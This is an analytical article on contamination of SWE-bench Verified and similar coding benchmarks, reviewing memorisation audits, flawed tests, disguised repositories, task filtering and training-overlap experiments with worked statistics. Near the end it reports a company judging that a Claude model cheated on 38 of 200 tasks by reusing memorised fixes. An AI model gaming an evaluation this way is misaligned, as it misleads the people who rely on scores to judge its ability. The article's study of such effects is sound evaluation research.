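For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's name, problem statement, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. It could change its questions, the other model's general instructions and the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might give it away, a second judge checked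 the strongest cases for leaked hints.

All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of problem statements for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the name of a Django task and part of its title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the same new condition as the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint didn't mention passwords, so the password check probably came from memory.

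OpenAI describes this answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. The gold patch checks for a missing username only after Django has looked for it under other names, such as `email`. GPT-5.2's version checks before that lookup, so it would reject logins that supply the username under another name. A model can therefore remember the key line of a fix without being able to produce a working patch.

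The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment from Astropy word for word, along with the code below it, but the gold patch for that task only deletes lines, and those are the lines Claude quoted. Claude could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix, and GPT-5's question had already explained what the change was about.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so the audit shows that each model had seen some of the benchmark but not how much. When the company questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This makes it less likely that GPT-5's questioning caused the results on Verified. However, Pro's gold patches are much longer, so they are harder to recite in full.

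A model that recalls nothing in 15 turns may still have seen the task. GPT-5 may not have asked the right question, or the model may recognise the fix only when it sees the code. The test would also miss the practice effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because their models improved on problems whose answers they had never seen. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test that limits the hints by revealing the issue piece by piece, but it too can detect only what a model recalls when asked.

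### Tests that favour a model that knows the fix

For the other half of the audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For a task in the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions.
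- In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the statement left out. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the statement describes only one of them.
- The other seven had various other problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. As Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, flawed tests are more common among the tasks that agents fail.

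These flaws give an advantage to models that have seen the fix. In the task django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its recorded reasoning includes "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1. OpenAI attributes the model's knowledge of the parameter to Django's release notes, so removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed this knowledge.

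A model that hadn't seen the fix might reasonably call the parameter `allow_new` or `can_create` instead of `edit_only` and fail. Suppose it picks `edit_only` 5% of the time, while a model that has seen the fix picks it 80% of the time. A pass is then 16 times as likely from the model that has seen the fix. If the two pass rates on a clearly specified task are 70% and 80%, a pass is hardly evidence of memory. Faulty tasks also matter more as scores rise, because the best models already solve most of the other tasks.

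GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them. Some of the other solutions could be good guesses, because a model that knows Django well has a sense of how its developers name things.

Later scores raise the same question. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. To reach 95.5%, Mythos 5 must have solved at least 59 of the flawed tasks. It may have known what the tests required, or guessed, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic about whether the tasks could be solved. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

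OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. The flawed tests are reason enough to stop using Verified to compare the best models, but OpenAI's explanation has less support because the audit didn't measure how much exposure had raised any model's score.

### Guessing which file to change

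Another approach is to ask the model a question it shouldn't be able to answer reliably without having seen the code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and an issue's text, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

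OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% of tasks correct. On tasks from seven popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, the top score was 53% according to the abstract, but 56% according to the paper's chart.

A model can often guess the file without having seen the task. For example, one issue for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reports an error in `RidgeClassifierCV` and includes code that imports the `linear_model` module. Anyone who knows the library would look for a ridge regression file in the linear models folder. The 76% is therefore less informative than the difference in accuracy between sets of tasks.

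The table shows the average of the ten models' scores in the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues that contain file paths or import statements.

| Tasks | Number | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench's projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
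| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The paper attributes much of the gap to familiarity with SWE-bench's 12 projects. But the models did about equally well on newer issues from those projects and on issues from other projects. They did better only on the older issues, which suggests they remember something about those issues or their fixes.

A gap of nearly 20 points between older and newer issues from the same projects is hard to explain without some memorization, though other factors could account for part of it. The projects may have moved or added files since the models were trained, and the bugs that remain in a mature project may be harder to locate. Verified's small lead over the rest of SWE-bench could be due to OpenAI's reviewers having removed the vaguest issues from it.

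It is less clear that this memory affects benchmark scores. An agent that can search the repository will often find the right file anyway, so remembering the path may save it only a few steps.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam also tested whether models could reproduce the code itself. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to write them again, using the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

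However, a bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model that had memorised only the old version would score well too. To check this, the team also compared each answer with the old version. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version, but only by a few percentage points. Most of the overlap was therefore with code that both versions share. This is stronger evidence that the models remembered the project than that they remembered the fix.

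In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short and easy to predict. The team ran this test only on Verified, so there is no comparison with tasks the models couldn't have seen.

The tests also rank models' memory differently. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o reproduced passages in 18.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for o3-mini, but o3-mini named the correct file more often (68% against 62%). A low score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model is free of contamination.

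### Solving the same task repeatedly

An agent that works out a solution will usually write it a little differently each time, while one that recites a memorised patch may repeat it exactly. Song (2026) used this idea in *Cross-Context Verification* to test Claude Opus 4.6 on nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model attempted each task five times in separate conversations, with its randomness setting at zero. Even at zero, small differences in how the hardware runs a model can produce different answers.

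Song combines the results into a contamination score:

CS = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

Here g is the patches' average similarity to the gold patch, d is how much they differ from one another, and s is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

| Task | Difference between patches (d) | Similarity to gold patch (g) | Average time | Score |
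|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.5 s | 1.000 |
| django-11099 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 5.5 s | 0.956 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.002 | 0.283 | 7.3 s | 0.641 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.451 | 0.297 | 16.8 s | 0.509 |
| Five others | 0.557–0.714 | 0.093–0.414 | 16.5–21.4 s | 0.368–0.529 |

The first task is the missing-username task from OpenAI's audit. Claude wrote the same patch five times without visible reasoning. It hadn't been shown the repository, yet the patch applied cleanly and passed the tests. Claude must have remembered the surrounding lines of Django's code, and it probably remembered the fix as well.

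But an identical answer can also mean that a task has one obvious solution. The fix for django-11099 only changes the end of a text pattern in two places, from `$` to `\Z`, so that usernames can't end in a line break. A programmer who knows Python's patterns might write the same fix every time. The control tasks were ones that most systems on public leaderboards had failed to solve, so Song was comparing small, easy fixes with hard ones. The answers to these would vary by different amounts even if the model remembered none of them. A fairer comparison would use equally simple fixes written after the model was trained.

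For astropy-7606, Claude repeatedly wrote almost the same patch, but it didn't match the gold patch and never applied. Song interprets this as memory of some other solution combined with a faulty test. The model could also be making the same mistake consistently.

Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions. This result is partly circular, because the final labels depend on the same behaviour that the score measures. The separation is imperfect under the labels Song gave the tasks beforehand, because astropy-13236, a suspected case, scored below one of the controls.

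In OpenAI's test, Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted a comment from Astropy's code for that same task. Song counts the earlier suspicion as a false positive because Opus 4.6 wrote different patches each time and explained its reasoning. The two results would be compatible even if the model were the same, since the quoted comment was in the code before the fix and so didn't show that Claude knew the fix.

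### Comparing patches with the gold patch

*SWE Atlas* introduces a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and 90 test-writing tasks. *SWE Atlas* checks for memorisation by measuring the Jaccard similarity between the lines added by each successful patch and those added by the gold patch.

On refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The team concludes that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination.

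The team says that agents in the refactoring results shared a third to half of their added lines with the gold patch, but the true share is probably higher because the similarity score divides the shared lines by all the distinct lines in the two patches. If two patches add 100 lines each and share 68, the similarity is 68/132, or about 0.52, even though 68% of each patch's lines are shared.

An average can also hide copying. If an agent copied half of its patches exactly and wrote the other half from scratch, its average similarity could still be close to 0.5. The team argues that copying would produce a cluster of patches with similarities near 1, but publishes only the averages.

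High similarity wouldn't prove that an agent remembered the reference solution either. Refactoring often means moving existing code, and most of these tasks specify the functions that the new code must provide, so two programmers who never saw each other's work will add many of the same lines. Tests leave more freedom in names, examples and structure, which could explain why the agents' tests look so different from the reference ones. Their low similarity is fairly good evidence against copying, but an agent could still remember which cases to test and write the tests differently.

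### Anthropic's memorisation screens

Anthropic uses a similar comparison but tries to allow for natural overlap. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic reports that it filters benchmark material from its training data but still sees signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

A Claude model compares every patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the solution came from memory. It looks for evidence such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignores overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flags patches that copy many of the gold patch's comments. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models compared, the company removes the task and recalculates all the scores.

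With a cutoff of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The system card shows the filtered scores only as curves on a chart, but subtracting 3.5 points from each unfiltered lead gives the minimum lead after filtering.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Minimum lead after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
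| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Mythos Preview also stayed well ahead at the other cutoffs Anthropic tried. The company concludes that memory doesn't explain the improvement, noting that the model also improved on private benchmarks.

This is good evidence that copied patches don't account for most of the lead. But the screen can't detect every use of memory. An agent that remembers the name `edit_only` and writes the rest of the code itself may produce a patch that differs greatly from the gold patch. The screen may also remove tasks that the model solved honestly. Anthropic describes the cutoff as deliberately strict for this reason, and calls the method approximate.

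Removing tasks that any model may have memorised is also less cautious than Anthropic suggests. If the screen removed 50 tasks that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solve, Mythos Preview's lead on Verified would grow from 13.1 to 14.6 points, because the same difference in solved tasks would be divided by a smaller total. The lead shrinks only when the removed tasks include a disproportionate number that Mythos Preview solved and Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of these harder tasks.

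In one run, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then appeared to recall the reference solution at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. Song suggests that a model either recalls a solution completely or reasons its way to one, but this run seems to include both. The match with the reference solution also doesn't show that the model needed its memory to solve the task.

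Endor Labs, a software security company, tested a later model, Claude Fable 5, on 200 tasks from the company's own benchmark. It judged that the model had cheated on 38 of them, almost always by using fixes memorized in training. The company notes that prompt instructions cannot prevent this.

Anthropic gives less detail in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* says the headline scores leave out the flagged tasks, but in a footnote Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without them. It doesn't list the tasks or give the filtered scores. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that this prevents comparing Opus 4.7's 64.3% on Pro with the 58.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

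The missing figures could matter. If the screen flagged 15% of Pro's tasks, the upper end of the range for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 had solved them all, its score on the remaining tasks would be 58.0%. That is an extreme case, and GPT-5.5's score would change too, since it probably solved some of the same tasks. Anyone with both models' results and a list of the flagged tasks could recalculate the two scores.

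## How much benchmark exposure raises scores

Knowing that a model has seen a benchmark is not enough to determine how many points the exposure added to its score. The increase may depend on when the model saw the benchmark.

Researchers study the effect of exposure during pretraining by altering the benchmark tasks or comparing groups of tasks, because nobody retrains a frontier model without the benchmark's projects to measure it. The training sets for SFT and RL are much smaller, so researchers can leave some projects out and measure how scores change.

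### Disguising the repository

If a model relies on having seen Django before, its score should fall when Django no longer looks like Django. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* tests this with a method called SchrodingerRepo, which changes each task in four ways but keeps the program's behaviour the same:

1. A model rewrites the problem statement, and a second model checks that no requirement got lost.
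2. A translator replaces the project's own names and file paths. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` everywhere else too. The translator converts the agent's commands back to the original names before they run.
3. In the files that the gold patch edits, functions and classes appear in a different order.
4. A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but works the same way, bug included.

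After the third and fourth changes, the tests must give the same results as before, to check that the bug is still there and nothing else has broken. At the end of a run, the program converts the agent's edits back to the original code and grades them in the usual way.

Three models attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The table shows pass@1, averaged over three differently disguised versions of each task.

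| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| New problem statement | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names and paths | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, three models' scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points, mostly because of the new names. Rewording the issue made little difference, so the models weren't relying on its exact text. The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

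These drops are small compared with the share of tasks the models seemed to recognise. When people revealed each issue piece by piece, every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. Evidently, recognising a task doesn't often determine whether a model can solve it.

The drop on Verified also doesn't prove that memory was involved, because odd names could make code harder for anyone to follow and a translator can make mistakes. As a control, the team disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model couldn't have seen their fixes. A similar drop there would have meant that the disguise itself made tasks harder, but the model scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise.

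That result is encouraging but weak. GPT-5.4-mini kept 76% of its original score on Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have reduced the number solved from 19 to 14 or 15, a change that could easily go undetected in a sample of 110. The margin of error is about 10 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The control also covers only one model.

The number of steps is better evidence. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's average steps per task by 76% on Verified, from 11 to 20, but by only 8% on the newer tasks, from 16 to 17. So the agent had been taking shortcuts on Verified that it didn't have on the newer tasks, and the disguise removed them. In one Django task, an agent went straight to the right file and finished in 37 steps. With the names changed, it took 217 steps to submit the same patch.

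A model can know Django well without having seen the answers to SWE-bench. A programmer who has used Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and that wouldn't be evidence of contamination. The newer tasks used as a control come from a different mix of projects, so they can't separate knowledge of a project from knowledge of a particular fix. Newer tasks from SWE-bench's own 12 projects would separate the two better. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam used such tasks when they asked models to guess file paths.

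A second experiment suggests that general familiarity with a project accounts for some of the loss. The team disguised three other projects and asked models how the code works, a task with no fix to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed.

The drop of 6 to 11 points could therefore overstate the effect of having seen the benchmark. It could also understate the effect, because an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix can still apply that idea after the names change.

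### Removing tasks whose fixes were in the code

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. Its method needs only a model's text output, each project's public history and the cutoff date of the model's training data.

The first stage tests whether a project was in the training data. It finds pieces of code that occur repeatedly in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere, then gives the model the text before that word and checks whether it can supply the word. A model that never saw the project will sometimes guess correctly, so the method calculates how surprising the number of hits would be from guessing alone:

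p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here n is the number of prompts, k the number of hits, and P₀ the chance of a lucky hit. Suppose P₀ is 0.1 and a model gets 6 of 20 prompts right. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is 0.011, so the model has probably seen the project. The actual method also gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words.

The second stage checks, without using the model, whether the developers' fix (the gold patch) was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. If every part of the patch closely matches something in that version, the method counts the task as contaminated. If the match is unclear, it copies the corresponding code from that version into the buggy program and runs the tests.

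Wu and colleagues tested the method on open models with known training data. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the method flagged 98% of the tasks whose fixes were in that data and 9% of the others. Four standard methods based on the model's token probabilities did little better than chance. These figures measure only how well a method detects that a fix was in the training data, not whether the model learned it.

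BenchChecker was then applied to leaderboard results. Its first stage flagged every project in both benchmarks for every closed model, so only the second stage determined which tasks to keep. For most of the ten best systems on Verified, it kept 174 of the 500 tasks. The systems' scores on those tasks were 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the full benchmark.

However, the remaining tasks were harder. The table groups them by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought a developer would need, and gives results for Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, the system with the largest drop.

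| Estimated time | All tasks | Kept tasks | Score on all | Score on kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 (39%) | 57 (33%) | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| 15–60 minutes | 261 (52%) | 91 (52%) | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| 1–4 hours | 42 (8%) | 25 (14%) | 33.3% | 24.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 33.3% | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 174 | 70.4% | 62.1% |

If this system had solved the same share of each group as before, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score from 70.4% to 67.3%. That accounts for about 3 of the 8.3 points. Repeating the calculation for all ten systems gives an average drop of 6.4 points, of which 2.9 come from the harder mix.

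The other 3.5 points could come from memory, from chance (a score based on 174 tasks has a standard error of about 3.6 points), or from differences in difficulty that four broad groups don't capture. A task stays in the set only if its fix is newer than the cutoff, or if the fix is older but later disappeared. Most of Verified's fixes are old, so the kept tasks mainly involve code that developers later rewrote, and such code may well be harder to repair.

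Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where all ten systems lost more than 20% of their score. They suggest that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard. But this group has only 25 kept tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet solved six of them, compared with the eight expected from its original rate. The other systems attempted nearly the same tasks, so their results are not independent confirmation. On the largest group, the 15–60 minute tasks, the changes in the ten scores ranged from −3.4% to +2.1%.

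Exposure also often did not help. All ten systems failed 30 tasks whose fixes were in the code before the cutoff. In 16 of these, they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

#### Relative drops and points

On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, the largest relative drop was 55.9%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that contamination affects this benchmark more severely. In percentage points, though, the two benchmarks look similar. The system with the 55.9% drop, which used Llama 4, solved 20 of all 128 tasks (15.6%) and 4 of the 58 kept ones (6.9%), a drop of 8.7 points. The largest drop on Verified was 8.3 points. The relative drop is large because the system solved few tasks to begin with.

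The difficulty labels explain very little of this Java result. At its original success rates, the system would have solved about nine of the kept tasks, but it solved four. Memorization is therefore a more plausible explanation here than on Verified, though the difference is only about five tasks.

The same problem affects the trend over time. Wu and colleagues report that the relative drop on Verified shrank from about 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 ones, and conclude that newer models generalise better. The 5% comes from a single system, based on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed. The other 2025 systems in that comparison lost 8.7% to 14.7%. In percentage points, the drop was 9.5 for GPT-4 in 2023, 4.1 for Doubao-Seed, and 6.7 to 9.3 for the other 2025 systems. The effect may have shrunk, but by much less than the relative drops suggest.

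BenchChecker also counts more tasks as clean for newer models. It kept 132 tasks for GPT-4 and 174 for Claude 4, because more of the old fixes had been rewritten by Claude 4's later cutoff. Those fixes are still in the projects' histories and old releases, so a model trained on pull requests, as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next are, can still be trained on a fix that is long gone from the current code. For models trained on full histories, Wu and colleagues recommend removing every project that the first stage detects, which would leave no tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

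### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

*SWE-rebench* tests models on 294 fresh tasks from 169 Python repositories. Every model ran in the same basic scaffold, with the same prompts and up to 128,000 tokens of context.

The team compared the results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that some of the Verified scores "might be inflated" by contamination. This caution is appropriate, because a lower score on fresh tasks can have several causes. In the disguise experiment, for example, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the newer SWE-rebench tasks, a gap of nearly 30 points, but disguising the Verified repositories lowered its score by only 11 points.

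Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. People screened Verified for flawed tasks, while *SWE-rebench* relies on a model whose labels for faulty tests were only 67% accurate on human-labelled examples. The two benchmarks also draw their tasks from different projects.

Comparing two models on both sets avoids some of this problem. Suppose models A and B both solve 40% of the fresh tasks, but A solves 70% of the old ones and B solves 60%. Both models attempt the same tasks, so a difference in average difficulty between the sets can't explain A's lead on the old one. Exposure could explain it, but so could greater skill with the kinds of project in the old set.

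### An experiment with known exposure

All of these comparisons rely on inferring what a model was exposed to. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) instead controlled what two models were exposed to and measured the result.

Each task has an answer that nobody can work out. In a simplified example, a Python function must return every record whose value is at least some threshold. The task gives a code name and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9), and a private list matches the code name to one of them. Singh ran all four versions of each program on hidden data to make sure exactly one passed every check. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

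Singh wrote 2,048 of these tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. For each language, one copy of a model learned the answers to half of the tasks, and another copy learned the rest. Singh could then test each task on one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. This removes the main weakness of BenchChecker's comparison, because the exposed and unexposed tasks are identical.

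| Model | Language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Exposure raised the score in all four cases, even when Singh reworded the tasks (by 3.2 to 10.3 points) or renamed the tables and fields (by 2.8 to 5.6 points). Renaming roughly halved the gain for Gemma on SQL and for Mistral on Python but made no real difference in the other two cases. A disguise like SchrodingerRepo's may therefore leave some of the gain from exposure.

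The gains are modest given that each answer appeared in 64 training examples. If a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is r + 0.25(1 − r). Gemma's 35.7% on SQL then corresponds to recalling about 14% of the answers, and Mistral's 28.1% to about 4%.

These gains depend heavily on the set-up. Singh applied the trained changes at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, and used an unusually high level of randomness for Gemma on SQL; other settings would probably give different gains. The exposure also came from fine-tuning on concentrated examples, whereas a pretraining set might contain a benchmark fix only a few times among trillions of tokens. The tasks were also designed so that skill wouldn't help, whereas an agent can often repair a bug without remembering the fix. The experiment shows that exposure can raise scores, but it can't be used to estimate the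 size of the increase on SWE-bench.

### Training on the benchmark's own projects

Overlap during SFT and RL is easier to study on realistic tasks. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 230 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model first learned from its own recorded runs, with more weight on good and varied ones. RL then rewarded it for correct patches and for tests that could distinguish correct patches from wrong ones.

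The other 270 tasks were not used in training. 180 of them came from projects that also supplied training tasks, and 90 came from other projects. If training on a project's tasks teaches the model something specific to that project, its score should rise more on the 180 than on the 90.

| Tasks | Number | Before training | After SFT | After RL | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 230 | 33.9% | 37.4% | 45.7% | 11.7 |
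| Unused, same projects | 180 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| Unused, other projects | 90 | 28.9% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 11.1 |

The two unused groups gained exactly the same amount. The model scored 4.4 points higher on the training projects both before and after training, so comparing only the final scores would have been misleading.

Mohsin and colleagues interpret the equal gains as a sign that the model learned general skills instead of recalling fixes. That is the most natural reading, but the groups are small. The gains amount to 20 tasks in one group and 10 in the other, and they report no margin of error for the comparison.

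A rough margin can be calculated. If training makes the model solve u tasks that it used to fail, and fail l tasks that it used to solve, the standard error of the gain in a group of n tasks is

SE = √(u + l − (u − l)²/n) / n

The published scores give only u − l. In the best case, the model never lost a task it could already solve, so u is 20 and l is 0 in the larger group. The standard error of the gain is then 2.3 points for the larger group and 3.3 for the smaller one, and the standard error of the difference between the gains is 4.1. In a much worse case, the results before and after training would be unrelated.

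| Assumption | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin | True difference needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task lost | 4.1 points | ±8 points | 11 points |
| Results unrelated | 8.7 points | ±17 points | 24 points |

The truth is probably in between, because agents fail some tasks they solved in an earlier run but tend to solve the same easy ones. Even in the best case, this result could have arisen by chance if training on the same projects had added 8 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 16 times as many tasks, or more than 4,000.

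Perhaps more surprisingly, training on the exact benchmark tasks raised the score on them by only 0.6 points more than on unused tasks (first row of the table), and the model still failed more than half of the tasks it had trained on. The margin of error is again at least 5.6 points, but a large effect would have been visible. The likely reason there was none is that the model practised on its own attempts and wasn't shown the developers' fixes (the gold patches). Training on those fixes, or on runs by a teacher that had memorised them, could have a much larger effect.

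The 270 unused tasks also weren't strictly held out. Before training, Mohsin and colleagues ran their search methods on all 500 tasks and used what they learned to design the training. This could have raised scores on both unused groups equally, in which case comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

### Gains on other benchmarks

Testing the trained model on a different benchmark avoids that last problem. Mohsin and colleagues' model rose from 2.3% to 15.7% on SWE-Bench Pro after SFT, and to 20.2% after RL. The total gain of 17.9 points is larger than on Verified, even though none of the training tasks came from Pro.

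Most of this improvement looks like recovery from a very poor start. Before training, 39% of the model's runs on Pro had formatting errors or overran the context, and SFT cut this to 26%. RL without SFT also raised the score to 15.5%, so either kind of training was enough to get the model working. A fairer comparison is between the model after SFT and the same model after further RL, which added 4.5 points on Pro, 7.8 on the unused Verified tasks and 7.6 on SWE-PolyBench, another repository benchmark. The smaller gain on Pro might mean that some of the improvement was specific to Verified, but Pro's tasks are also much harder, and the SWE-PolyBench gain, which nearly matches the one on Verified, is evidence against this.

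Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, provide a broader test with a stronger model. The team works at Surge AI, which supplies training data. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 other command-line tasks, all written by experts for the purpose. The reward was the share of new requirements met, or zero if the agent broke a pass-to-pass test. A check found no overlap between the training and benchmark tasks, though the paper doesn't describe how the check worked.

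Four of the six benchmarks came out after the team collected its training tasks. One of them, DeepSWE, is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name.

| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
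| DeepSWE | Yes | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Yes | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Several of these gains are uncertain individually, including the one on SWE-Bench Pro (p = 0.059), but together they are convincing. Mehta and colleagues pooled the results and found an average gain of 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. They counted the last two versions of Terminal-Bench once because those versions share most of their tasks. The pooled gain on the newer benchmarks was also significant.

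Copying benchmark tasks into the training set can't explain gains on benchmarks that didn't exist yet. The agent's runs suggest that it instead learned to follow specifications more closely. On DeepSWE, the original model's typical failed run already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, it built nearly everything on a list of 20 requirements but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the specification said and passed all 137.

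In an earlier experiment by the same group, training a model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. A jump in a benchmark score after training is therefore not good evidence of contamination by itself.

Neither study measures how much overlap with the benchmarks would have raised scores. Measuring that would have required training a second copy of Kimi on the same number of tasks from the benchmarks' own projects.

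### Why no estimate can be subtracted from a score

None of these estimates can be subtracted from a published score to give the model's real ability. Changing the names in a repository removes the benefit of knowing the project as well as any memory of the fix, and removing suspect tasks leaves a harder set of tasks. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count some of the same memory twice. The training experiments measure how much a model gained from particular training, but not what it learned in pretraining, which was the same before and after.

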